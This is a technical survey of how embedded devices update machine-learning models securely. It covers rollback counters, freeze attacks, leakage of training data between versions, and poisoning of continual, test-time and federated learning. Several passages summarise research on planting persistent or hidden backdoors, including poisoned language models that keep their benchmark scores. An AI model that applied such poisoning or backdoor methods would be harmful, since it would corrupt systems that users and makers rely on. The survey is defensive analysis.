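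*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) addresses how to replace a stolen model, and evaluates a replacement by the transfer rate from the old model to the new one. That rate matters only while the new model is running. If an attacker restored the old model, the rate would return to 100%, however different the new model was.

A device usually starts protecting against the return of an old model by checking the manifest's sequence number and rejecting any number lower than one it already holds. RFC 9124, by Moran and colleagues, lets makers use the release time as this number so that several teams don't have to coordinate. But if a maker signed a model dated 2062 by mistake, cars that installed it would reject every correctly dated update, and the maker would have to number later updates upward from the wrong date.

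### Counters and fuses

The device has to store the highest version number it has accepted. If it keeps that number in an ordinary file, an attacker who can write to the storage can lower the number, or restore old copies of the file and the model together.

A monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase, prevents this. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) describes a common way to build one on phones. Part of the storage chip shares a secret key with the protected part of the processor. Messages between the two carry an authentication code made with that key, along with a count of past writes. Malicious software in the main operating system therefore can't forge a new value or replay an old one.

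*MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees in trusted hardware, stores a hash chain with the model. Each new batch of data *d*ₙ changes the stored value to

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₙ),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The value depends on every batch so far and on their order. But an old value was correct in its time, so a chain protects against rollback only if the latest value is somewhere the attacker can't rewind.

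Some chips instead use one-time fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. These fuses can't count in ordinary binary, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean clearing two bits. The device has to blow one more fuse at each step, so 32 fuses can count only to 32.

A software maker that blows a fuse only after a serious flaw may never run out, but blowing one with every weekly model would use up 32 fuses in under eight months. The device could still install new models after that, but it would also accept every model released since the last fuse was blown. Blowing a fuse every four weeks would make the supply last about two and a half years, though at any given time an attacker could restore up to three retired models. Frequent model updates therefore require a counter in rewritable protected storage.

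### Expiry dates and revocation lists

A counter can't stop an attacker from installing an outdated model on a device that has missed many updates. Suppose a car with model 10 has been off the road for a year, and the maker has since released model 60. An attacker sends the car model 40, whose weaknesses are well known by now. The car accepts it because 40 is higher than 10.

An expiry date in the manifest can stop an attacker from passing off an old update as current, unless the attacker can set the device's clock back. Moran and colleagues recommend different checks for different attackers. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show the owner the expiry date and ask for confirmation. If the owner might be the attacker, the device needs to consult a trusted time server.

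A revocation list identifies individual versions that the device must refuse. It can ban a faulty model 41 and still allow model 40, which a counter can't do. But the list needs its own protection against rollback, because an attacker who restores last month's list removes every ban the maker has added since. A moving-target defence bans every retired model anyway, which a counter can do with a single number.

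### Old software on updated phones

*Spill the TeA* documents how these protections fail in practice, though it studied trusted apps on phones rather than machine learning models. Trusted apps are small signed programs that run in the protected part of a phone's processor and handle payments, disk encryption and face recognition. The phone stores them as ordinary files, so an attacker who controls the main operating system can supply an old version with a known flaw.

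Busch and colleagues collected 1,330 system images for 51 phone models from five makers. The images contained 35,541 copies of trusted apps, which the team checked for 37 known vulnerabilities. They found only 190 rollback counter increases, all by Samsung. On 29 of the 51 phone models, the newest system software still accepted at least one vulnerable app. The team also broke into two major trusted environments on fully updated phones.

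The failures had several causes. One trusted environment's app format had no counter, and some makers had counters available but didn't raise them. When Samsung did raise a counter to block a vulnerable app, it was on average 99 days after the flaw became public. Dropping an app from later releases didn't help, because the phone would still load the old signed file.

A vendor that raises a counter only for serious flaws also shows attackers which updates fixed them. Samsung raised the counter of a copy-protection app on its Galaxy A10 after fixing a critical flaw, but not on the S10, A40 and S20, which used the same code. The researchers then carried out a rollback attack on the S10. A moving-target defence avoids revealing this information if it raises the counter with every model.

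Samsung's newest phones in the study raised their counters regularly, but the company told the researchers it couldn't extend the fix to the older phones they had reported. Google's newer Pixel phones load trusted apps only as part of the whole system image, so an attacker can't swap in a single old app. But *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at the December 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, still described missing rollback protection as widespread on Android.

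### Keeping a way back

Makers also restore old models on purpose. *TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes Google's software for running models on servers. The software lets an operator return to an older version when a new one proves faulty. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), on attack detection near small connected devices, requires model updates to be reversible.

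A device can't tell the maker's rollback from an attacker's if both use the same signed file. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), the usual protections for cloud software have this problem because they record only moves to newer versions and can't mark a rollback as authorised.

A car with two storage slots shows where the conflict lies. It is running model 41 and is about to receive model 42.

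| Stage | Slot A | Slot B | Lowest version the car accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 41, running | Free | 41 |
| After the download | 41, running | 42, signature and hash checked | 41 |
| During the trial | 41, in reserve | 42, running | 41 |
| After a successful trial | 41, refused | 42, running | 42 |

During the trial, model 42 classifies some stored photographs of signs. If it fails or the software crashes, the startup program returns to model 41. The car should raise the counter only after model 42 passes. If the car raised it earlier and model 42 turned out to be faulty, the car would have no usable model. The trusted-app loader that Busch and colleagues describe has the same risk, because it raises the stored number as soon as it accepts a newer version. If the car never raised the counter, an attacker could restore model 41 at any time.

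An attacker who can make model 42 fail its trial, for instance by cutting the power at every restart, can keep the car on model 41. The car can't fully prevent this, but it can report repeated failures to the maker.

A successful trial also leaves the car without a fallback if model 42 develops a problem a week later. The maker could let the counter lag one version behind, so that model 41 remains usable until model 43 arrives. But with weekly renewal, each model would then stay restorable for 14 days. An attacker who can force a rollback and needs 10 days to build an attack would have a working one for 4 days out of every 7.

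The maker can recover more safely by signing the old weights again under a new version number, which turns the rollback into an ordinary update. This is quick, but attackers already know those weights. The maker could instead fill the spare slot with a tested reserve model that has never been in service, and give it the same version number as the running model. If all cars had the same reserve, attackers could extract it from their own car and study it in advance, so a different reserve for each car would be better.

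### Old parts with a new model

An attacker can do as much harm by restoring only the old preprocessing code, labels or alarm threshold as by restoring the whole system, and every part will still have a valid signature. If a new classifier expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the old code supplies values from 0 to 255, the classifier will probably misread most signs. In a design like Morphence-2.0, where a detector decides which models answer, an attacker could restore an old detector that they know how to evade.

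A manifest can prevent this by listing the hashes of the other manifests it depends on. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), which describes language models assembled from replaceable parts, lists many things to record, including the tokenizer (which splits text into units), the memory contents and the rules for when to stop writing. It also warns that restoring old files doesn't guarantee the old behaviour, which can depend on hardware and other software too. A maker who returns to an old model should therefore test it again.

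The hash check on the starting file is especially important when a model update sends only the differences from the previous version. Moran and colleagues think it unlikely that such an update, applied to the wrong firmware, would produce something that works but is vulnerable. This is less reassuring for a model, because if the update is a list of numbers to add to the weights, adding them to the wrong weights still gives a network that runs, and the only symptom may be more misread signs.

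### Keeping a device on its old model

A freeze attack keeps a device from learning that a newer version exists, or from installing it. Jamming the car's connection may be enough, and the attacker doesn't have to forge or restore anything. In the earlier timing example, the attacker needed ten days to build an up-to-date attack, and weekly renewal limited the success rate to 7%. If that attacker blocks updates for an extra 30 days, the same model stays in use for 37 days and the attacker has an up-to-date attack for the last 27. The average success rate over the 37 days rises to about 75%.

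TUF's expiring timestamp would alert the car, but the maker still has to decide how the car should respond. A phone app can refuse to run an expired model, but a car can't safely stop reading signs mid-journey. It might warn the driver and rely more on speed limits stored in its map. A car that generates its own models can keep renewing them without a connection.

Devices also fall behind without any attack. Suppose a maker releases a model every *T* days and cars connect at random, once every *d* days on average. At a typical moment, the share of cars with the latest model is

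1 − (*d*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*d*)).

If the maker releases a model every week and cars connect at random times, an average of 86% of cars run the newest model when they connect about once a day, but 21% do when they connect about once every 14 days. A maker gains little by releasing models much more often than cars connect.

Figures on how long old models stay in use are hard to find, but studies of phones give some idea. Busch and colleagues cite an average phone life of two and a half to three years, and many of the phones they studied still accepted vulnerable software even with every available update installed. Once a maker stops supporting a product, its last machine learning model becomes a fixed target for the rest of the product's life, which can be more than a decade for a car or sensor.

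### Starving a defence of time

A device that makes its own models may still not replace them fast enough under a flood of queries. Ryan and colleagues see this risk in every defence that refreshes its models, not only in Morphence.

An attacker can delay a new model by keeping the device busy with queries. Suppose a device should replace its pool of ten models every 1,000 queries. Building a pool takes an hour if nothing interrupts it, answering a query takes a tenth of a second, and the device always answers waiting queries before it builds. An attacker who keeps it busy 95% of the time leaves three minutes an hour for building. If the device has no finished pool ready, the next one takes 20 hours, and the old pool will have answered 684,000 queries by then.

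Ryan and colleagues suggest replacing the models one at a time, or generating them quickly as Sardino does. In this example, the first option would bring in a new model every two hours, but renewing the whole pool would still take 20 hours. Reserving half of the processor's time for building models would cut the full renewal to two hours, or 36,000 queries. To keep the total to 1,000 queries, the device would have to accept only about one every four seconds. A malware scanner with that limit would also delay ordinary files, so the attacker would have disrupted it in another way.

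Overload is a bigger threat to such a scanner than to a car, because outsiders can send the scanner any number of files, whereas someone who puts stickers on signs can't make the car's camera record more frames. Designs that renew their models only when the device is idle, as DeepMTD does, are similarly exposed, since an attacker can block renewal by keeping the device busy.

### Learning which weaknesses an update fixed

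Attackers often compare a patched program with the previous version to find the flaw that the patch fixed, then exploit it on machines without the patch. They could do something similar with models by running the same attacks on both versions. The images that only the old model gets wrong would be useful against cars that had not yet updated, and the images that the update made vulnerable, like those Angioni and colleagues found, would be useful against updated cars.

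Comparing two versions of a model probably reveals less than comparing software before and after a patch. A patch may change only a few lines of code, which can show an attacker where the flaw was, whereas retraining can change every weight. An attacker who has both models can also attack each one directly, so comparing them mainly saves effort.

### Learning what data an update added

Comparing versions can also reveal the data behind an update. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) sent the same 100 images to a classifier before and after an update and recorded the change in each of its ten class scores, which gave 1,000 numbers. They trained a network to infer the new data from those numbers, using 10,000 updates they made to a model of their own.

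When the update added a single CIFAR-10 photograph, the attack identified its class 96% of the time. When it added 100 photographs, the attack identified the most common class 29% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The attackers had data similar to the original training set, and real updates often add far more than 100 examples. The experiment shows that updates can leak information, but gives little evidence of how much a large update would leak.

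Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, recovered actual text. They studied language models like those that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. For a sequence of words *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, they added up how much more likely the new model *M*′ found each word than the old model *M* did:

Σ [*M*′(*t*ᵢ | earlier words) − *M*(*t*ᵢ | earlier words)].

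Their search builds sequences one word at a time and keeps those with the highest totals. In one test, they trained a model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appears six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the new model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

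The attack also works on deleted data. If a maker removes someone's messages and retrains the model, the deletion may expose those messages, because anyone who still has the old version can compare the two and look for what disappeared.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that showing only the top few suggestions weakened the attack without making the model less useful. But an attacker who has extracted a deployed model can read all the probabilities, so this defence no longer works. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence training, also reduced the leak, but it made training require more computation and the model less useful.

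### Following a long series of versions

A moving-target defence gives attackers many versions to compare. Fu, Hong and Deng (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, used 80 successive versions of language models and 60 of image classifiers to infer when a particular example entered and left the training data. A model's confidence on an example tends to settle soon after the example joins the data, but keeps fluctuating after it leaves. They trained a network to recognise these patterns in their own models, then applied it to the target model. If the examples were a phone user's health questions, the dates could reveal when that person was ill.

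The researchers' score combined the share of named versions that had really used the example with the share of the right versions that the attack found. The attack scored 84% to 91% for three small language models and 71% to 80% for three image classifiers. These scores overstate how well it works, because a simpler method that named nearly every version scored up to 82%. On a stricter score, which measures how well the inferred periods match the true ones, the new attack reached 64% to 84% and the simpler method 27% to 57%.

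Missing versions weakened the attack. In one test, the first score fell from 90% with every version to 73% with half of them and 48% with a quarter. But an attacker who owns a phone can save every model that arrives, so it is realistic to assume they have a complete series for a deployed model. Storing the weights in 8 bits, as many models on phones do, lowered the score to 80%, and using 4 bits lowered it to 63%.

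Saving up new data for fewer, larger updates may not help, because Fu and colleagues found that the attack worked better when each update changed more of the data. A maker can avoid this leak by retraining on the same data each time, as DeepMTD does, so that the versions differ only through random changes. But the models then can't learn about new signs, so the maker still has to add data occasionally.

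Deleted data is especially exposed when an attacker has the weights from before and after the deletion. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that using both versions raised the similarity between reconstructed and original chest X-rays from 0.50 to 0.90. According to *WARP* (2025), the difference between the two sets of weights mixes traces of the deleted data with traces of the remaining data, so subtraction alone is not enough. The paper's attack first filters out the part due to the remaining data.

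*TRACE* (2026), which reconstructs deleted text from two versions of a language model, notes that companies often keep old versions so that they can roll back. A phone with two slots may hold both versions, so an attacker could extract them from that phone alone. Overwriting the old model once the new one passes its trial prevents this, unless the attacker has already saved a copy.

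## What risks arise when the device makes its own model?

A model that a device makes for itself can be secret from everyone, including the manufacturer. This helps a moving-target defence, because an attacker can't get the same weights by buying another device. But it also means nobody has tested or signed the model before the device starts using it. If the device learns from its own sensors, an attacker can influence the model by manipulating what those sensors record. If devices share what they learn, one compromised device can affect all the others.

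### What the maker can sign

The maker can't sign a model's weights before the device makes them, but it can sign everything the device uses to make them. For DeepMTD, which disturbs and retrains a base model, this means signing the base model, the training images, the training code and settings such as the strength of the disturbance. For Sardino, it means signing the weight generator. The maker should also sign the acceptance test that each new model has to pass, including the test images, their labels and the pass mark, because an attacker could otherwise lower the pass mark.

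These signatures, together with attestation, can show that the device used approved ingredients. The resulting model could still be bad, because it also depends on random numbers that the maker never sees.

The maker could audit each model after the car retires it, without learning the one in use. Before using a new model, the car would send the maker a hash of the long random seed from which its software derives all the other random numbers. After retiring the model, the car would reveal the seed. The maker would check it against the hash, rebuild the model and test it thoroughly. This would catch a fault too late for the car that had it, but the maker could still correct the generator or the training code for the whole fleet.

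### How an acceptance test works

The device tests the new model on labelled images that were not used to train it, and rejects the model if it makes too many errors. Ryan and colleagues compare how the four refreshing designs check new models. Morphence and DeepMTD train every model until it is accurate enough, so they discard none. MTDroid, the Android malware detector, keeps the new detectors with the highest F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found. Sardino uses every classifier without testing it, because checking a set of 100 would take 7.2 seconds, or about 216 frames of video.

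A shorter test would not solve the problem. At the same speed, the car could test each classifier on only about 20 images in the 33 milliseconds between frames, even if it did nothing else. If the test allowed up to two errors in 20, a classifier that misreads a fifth of all signs would pass about 21% of the time.

Song and colleagues suggest renewing the models less often, so that each set can pass the full test first. This seems worthwhile, because an attacker who needs hours or days to copy a model and build an attack is no better off if each set lasts seven seconds instead of a thirtieth of a second. The test would still use processor time that the car's other software needs, so renewing the models every few minutes may be more practical.

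The maker can also test the generator before release by sampling its output. None of the 100,000 classifiers that Song and colleagues sampled did badly, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that used 100 classifiers for each of 30 frames a second could get a faulty one about every 11 seconds. The other 99 would normally outvote it. The vote would fail only if the same random numbers, or the same flaw in the generator, spoiled many classifiers at once.

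### What an acceptance test misses

A model can score well overall and still often misread one type of sign. If the 4,410 test images were spread evenly over the 43 classes in the German road-sign collection, each class would have about 103. A model that read every stop sign in the test correctly could still misread almost 3% of stop signs in general, again at 95% confidence. The maker can include more images of the signs that matter most for safety, but this makes the test slower.

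If a device uses the same images to decide when to stop training and whether to accept the model, the model's score will be slightly too high, because the device has picked the version that happened to do best on those images. It should keep a separate set of images for the final test.

Hidden triggers are even harder to find. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks that trained language models to insert biased content in one type of task. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and in the most favourable set-up they succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models. The poisoned models still scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard benchmarks. A road-sign classifier is much simpler, but a test on ordinary photographs would also miss a hidden trigger.

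A test on ordinary images also can't measure how often adversarial examples built on earlier models fool the new one. The device could check this by storing some of those examples and rejecting a new model that misclassifies too many of them. It would have to keep them out of its training data, or the new model might learn to resist those images but few others.

### Random numbers that an attacker can't guess

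If an attacker has the generator and can predict the random numbers, they can make an exact copy of the victim's model. How hard the numbers are to predict depends on the seed, however many the software derives from it. Sardino's generator takes 256 random numbers, but if the software derived them from a 32-bit seed, there would be only about 4.3 billion possible classifiers. At a tenth of a millisecond each, the study's test computer could generate all of them in five days.

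The attacker would still need to work out which model the car was running, for instance by comparing each model's answers with the car's, which is difficult from the roadside. A more serious mistake would be to seed every car's model generation with the same value or with the time the car was switched on. All the cars might then go through the same series of models, and an attacker could read the next one from their own car.

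Small devices are particularly prone to this mistake because they often have few sources of randomness just after they start. A hardware random number generator solves the problem if the chip has one. The device should use it to make a secret seed of at least 128 bits, then expand the seed with a cryptographic generator, whose past outputs do not reveal its future ones.

Unpredictable numbers are necessary but don't guarantee much, as the attackers who imitated DeepMTD's fork models showed.

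### Reconstructing a model after an accident

After a crash, investigators may need to know how the car classified a sign, but the model it used may have existed for only a thirtieth of a second. Song and colleagues propose logging the random seeds, at an estimated 5.5 megabytes an hour, or about 50 bytes a frame at 30 frames a second. Storing all 256 random numbers for each of 100 classifiers for every frame would take around 11 gigabytes an hour, so the estimate holds only if the software can later regenerate exactly the same numbers from a short seed.

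Besides the seeds, the log must record how many classifiers voted on each frame, because Sardino changes the number according to how busy the graphics processor is. Investigators also need the cropped image and the right version of the generator. The maker should encrypt the log and keep it separate from the source of new seeds, so that a thief can't use old entries to predict the next model.

Retraining is harder to reproduce than generation because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of training steps, so the same seed may not give the same model. A car that retrains its models overnight should therefore store the finished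 weights, which is practical when there is one new set a day.

### Learning from what the sensors record

So far, the device has made new models from data the maker supplied. It could also learn from data it records itself, which is called continual learning. *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that this suits devices with many sensors and keeps the data private. A car could learn what signs look like in local weather or after years in the sun. But an attacker could put up altered signs for it to learn from.

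The car usually has no correct labels for these pictures. If it uses its own answers as labels, a stop sign that it misreads as a speed limit becomes a training example of a speed limit, and the next model is more likely to make the same mistake. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which has to work on the current model, a poisoned training example can also affect later models.

How long the damage lasts depends partly on how often the attacker can poison updates. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes attackers by the number of training stages they can poison and how far they can alter the data in each. For illustration, suppose each update moves a model a tenth of the way towards the model that best fits its latest data. One poisoned update moves it 10% of the way to the attacker's goal, but after 20 clean updates it is only about 1.2% of the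 way there. If the attacker poisons one update in ten indefinitely, the model stays about 10% of the way there on average.

Real backdoors often fade in a similar way. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) reports that fine-tuning on clean data gradually removed backdoors that the attacker had planted only once. Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those added during a later update. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested three known backdoors on an image classifier that learned five tasks in sequence. All three failed after two or three further tasks.

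Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors that survive later training by relying on neurons whose weights hardly change. Such neurons exist because continual learning is meant to add new knowledge without erasing the old. The weights of 200 neurons that mattered for the first task changed by 0.05 on average during later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. The team reports high attack success rates with six continual-learning methods.

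These attackers need more access than someone who alters a few signs. One kind changes the training code, and the other controls an entire training stage. Signing the training code would stop an attacker from changing it on the device, but would not help if the maker had already copied malicious code from a public library and signed it.

The finding also matters for devices that never learn from their sensors. If the base model contains a backdoor, every fork model starts with it. DeepMTD's random disturbance and retraining might remove the backdoor, but the DeepMTD tests did not cover this.

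### Models that adapt while they are in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to unlabelled inputs just before it classifies them, for example when fog makes every picture paler than the training images. Many methods rely on batch normalisation, which rescales each value *z* inside the network to

(*z* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and the standard deviation. An ordinary network uses fixed values of *μ* and *σ* from training, while an adapting one recalculates them for each batch of inputs. Every image in the batch can therefore affect the answers for the rest. If an innocent image gives *z* = 2 in a batch where *μ* = 1 and *σ* = 1, the result is 1. If an attacker's images change these to *μ* = 3 and *σ* = 2, the same image gives −0.5.

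In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) put malicious images into batches of 200 to try to make the model give one untouched image a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs, ten malicious images succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods tested. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C images, ten succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time, and the attacker needed 40 to succeed 83% to 93% of the time.

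The attacker in these tests knew the model's current weights, could see other users' images and could submit any image. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these advantages. Its attacker knows only the original model, sees only their own images and can alter those only slightly. To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the answers it returns. The table shows the percentage of other users' CIFAR-10-C images that the model misclassified when the malicious images were spread evenly over time. Without adaptation, the model misclassified 43.8%.

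| Adaptation method | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 |

TENT adjusts the model to make its answers more confident, whether or not they are right. Under attack, it did much worse than leaving the model unchanged. CoTTA adapts using a running average of the weights, which reduces the effect of a single bad batch, and it kept nearly all its benefit under attack. However, on ImageNet-C, one attack raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4% when the malicious images came in bursts.

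An acceptance test after each adaptation would catch the damage to TENT, but probably not the attack described in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026). The attacker wants the model to misread only images with a chosen trigger, such as a small patch, and to treat all others normally. The original model contains no backdoor, but the attacker creates one during adaptation by placing other images in the same batch. The attack succeeded on 67% to 97% of triggered images, depending on the data, the trigger and the adaptation method, and the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal.

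Discarding images on which the model was uncertain did not help, because the model was more confident about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones. Keeping a running average of the weights, as in CoTTA, cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. The rate rose to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped their images while preparing them.

The attacks in all three studies assume a shared online service with many users. In a car, the attacker would need several altered objects in view along with the triggered sign, and their effect would have to survive changes in distance and light. The experiments altered digital images, so they don't show how often this would work on a road. A maker can limit lasting damage by starting each new model from the signed base model instead of the last adapted one, but that would not protect the batch in which the attack takes place.

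### New malware without reliable labels

Poisoning could affect MTDroid, an existing defence that refreshes its models by retraining on newly arrived apps. Its original data was labelled fairly carefully, with an app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did. Ryan and colleagues point out that the design has no comparable way to label new apps. MTDroid is also supposed to retrain after too many failures, but malware that the detector misses isn't recorded as a failure.

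If the detector uses its own verdicts as training labels, an attacker can corrupt the data used to train the next detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new apps are malicious and the detector misses ten of them. If it makes no other mistakes, about 1% of the apps it labels harmless are malware. If an attacker then submits 200 variants of one malicious program and half get through, that share rises to about 11%. Most of the mislabelled apps are now variants of that program, and they train the next detector to classify it as harmless.

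The device could wait until outside scanners had examined each app, but the detector would learn about new malware late. It could also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source, though an attacker with many accounts could get around that. For small devices, Ryan and colleagues suggest generating the models as Sardino does, without any local data, and having the maker send an updated base model when needed. This simpler arrangement gives up local learning but lets the maker check the labels.

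Makers currently have little research on which to base a more ambitious design. In their 2026 review of mobile AI, Huang and colleagues found that security research had studied only models that stay unchanged on the phone and had not explored the security of training on phones.

### When devices learn together

In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send only the changes in their weights to a server, which combines them into a new model for everyone. With *n* devices, simple averaging gives

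*w*(new) = *w* + (1/*n*) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ),

where *w* is the old weights and Δᵢ is the change from device *i*. If the honest changes are small, an attacker who wants the new weights to be *v* can send *n* · (*v* − *w*). The averaging divides this by *n*, and every device receives something close to *v*. The attacker could choose a *v* that reads all road signs normally except those with a certain mark, so one compromised car could give the entire fleet a backdoor.

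The server can easily spot an exaggerated update if it can inspect each update individually. But *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) notes that many systems use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the combined result.

Other defences replace the average with a rule less sensitive to outliers. Suppose five devices propose changing one weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50. The average is 10.16, but the median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 0.23. A rule called Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. An attacker who knows the rule can send an update just inside the normal range. *FedStrategist* (2025) argues that fixed rules are too predictable and that the server should adapt its defence to the situation.

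An attacker can also falsify the training data instead of altering the update. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) tested seven ways of combining updates in a system for detecting attacks on water infrastructure. Four of them accepted 73% to 100% of the updates trained on falsified sensor readings, perhaps because those updates came from real training and so did not stand out. The paper's own defence, which checks the readings before training, stopped this kind of poisoning but accepted every attacker who trained on genuine readings and altered the update afterwards. A system therefore needs to check both the data and the updates.

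### Changing which devices take part

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) applies the moving-target idea to federated learning by changing which devices contribute in each round, while the rule for combining updates stays the same. One neural network analyses the traffic reaching each device for signs that someone is taking it over. Another selects the participants by balancing accuracy against speed, with a penalty for including any device whose estimated risk is 75% or more.

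The team simulated ten devices learning to recognise denial-of-service attacks, in which floods of traffic overwhelm a network. An attacker controlled two to four of the devices and tried to push the shared model's weights towards −10 times their current values. Without an attack, accuracy reached 92% after five rounds. With the attack and no defence, it fell to 5%. The defence raised accuracy to 88% and excluded 92% to 96% of the poisoned updates. Against a subtler attack that keeps each weight within the range of the honest devices' weights, accuracy with the defence reached 86%.

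Most of the benefit seems to come from detecting compromised devices, because leaving out two devices at random raised accuracy to at most 57%. If exactly two of the ten devices are compromised, a random choice of two excludes both in only one of every 45 rounds on average. Leaving out four at random gave lower accuracy than leaving out two, probably because it discarded more updates from uncompromised devices.

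The detector is also unreliable. It missed 27% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 24% of normal traffic. Another version had a higher overall accuracy, 88%, but missed 88% of attacks. It is unclear how a detector that missed 27% of attacks led to the exclusion of over 90% of poisoned updates. The network that picks participants may also have learned to leave out devices that reduced accuracy.

The design assumes that the attacker takes over other people's devices through the network. Someone who poisons the model in their own car, or puts altered signs in front of other people's cars, creates no suspicious traffic. The experiment also did not include an attacker who disguises the traffic, and it simulated only ten devices, though the method is meant for large fleets.

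Federated learning also gives every participant the same new model, including an attacker who has one car in the scheme. The cars could disturb and retrain the shared model before using it, which would make their weights different again. But every car would have started from a model that the attacker had seen and perhaps helped to train.

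## What limits how often an embedded device can change its model?

The limit depends on the device. A battery-powered sensor may be able to change its model only once every couple of weeks, because each new model takes energy, memory and radio time. A phone can download a new model every night, and a car computer can generate one faster than it can test it. For cars and medical devices, the tightest limit is often approval, because regulators expect the maker to know what software each product runs.

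### Three classes of device

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip, found in sensors and household appliances. The memory and storage figures below for microcontrollers and phones come from Huckelberry and colleagues, and the power figures for both come from *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed, 2022). The car computer is the board on which Song and colleagues tested their defences.

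| | Microcontroller | Phone | Car computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Three development boards | Samsung Galaxy S24 | NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier |
| Working memory | 340 KB to 1 MB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Storage | 1 to 2 MB | 512 GB | 32 GB |
| Power | Under 3 mW | Hundreds of milliwatts to a few watts | 10 to 30 W |
| New model from the maker | Small models, infrequently | Yes, even nightly | Yes |
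| Retraining on the device | A few layers, with few images | Small models, while charging | Yes, while parked or charging |
| Weight generator | Only for very small classifiers | Probably | Yes, even for every camera frame |

Some devices exceed these figures. The Xavier went on sale in 2018, and its 2025 successor, the Jetson AGX Thor, has 128 GB of memory and draws 40 to 130 W. Microcontroller boards with cameras also need much more than 3 mW.

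### Retraining or generating

DeepMTD's 20 fork models took about 45 minutes to retrain on the Xavier. Song and colleagues ran the board at its 30 W setting, so the job used at most 22.5 watt-hours. A fully charged Galaxy S24 holds only about 15 watt-hours. A typical 12-volt car battery would lose about 3% of its capacity, but renewing the models for ten different tasks would use about 30%, and a car that did this every night could have trouble starting.

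Sardino's weight generator made 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds on the same board. Song and colleagues calculate that this is up to 1.35 million times faster per model than retraining. Part of the speedup comes from making smaller models. Each generated classifier has two convolutional layers of 32 filters and one output layer. For a colour image 32 pixels wide, such a classifier has on the order of 100,000 weights, while the fork models have 1 to 2.5 million.

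The method doesn't scale well to large models. The last stage of each part of the generator has 64 inputs, so the generator needs about 65 weights of its own for every weight it produces. For a classifier with 100,000 weights, the generator needs 6.5 million, or 26 MB in 32-bit numbers. It would need about 75 million for the smallest likely version of the fork models' network, and 130 billion for a language model with two billion weights. The generator would be smaller if it produced the weights in chunks, using the same network for each chunk. Song and colleagues suggest first training a small model to imitate the large one, then generating copies of the small one.

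Generation also has to share the processor with everything else the car does. At 30 frames a second, 10 milliseconds per frame is almost a third of the available time. Sardino therefore decides how many classifiers it can afford for each frame. If the camera delivers *x* frames a second, finding the signs takes *t* seconds and there are *k* signs, each sign gets

(1/*x* − *t*)/*k*

seconds. With 30 frames a second, 12 milliseconds to find the signs and three signs in view, that is 7 milliseconds per sign. A small decision tree predicts how long each possible number of classifiers would take, based on how busy the graphics processor has been and how much power it has drawn. The system then uses the largest number that fits, up to 100, because larger sets often exhausted the memory.

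In road tests, this kept the average at 33.0 milliseconds a frame, almost exactly the target. It didn't help when the camera images were 512 pixels wide, because finding the signs left no time for classifying them. A graphics processor is also essential, because the sign detector took about 20 seconds per frame without one.

### Running fork models one at a time

Running all 20 models at once on the Xavier was only 1.25 to 1.45 times faster than running them in turn, because they compete for the same processor. Song and colleagues therefore tried running them in turn and stopping early. The device picks three models at random and accepts their answer if enough of them agree. Otherwise it adds one model at a time until enough agree or it has used all 20.

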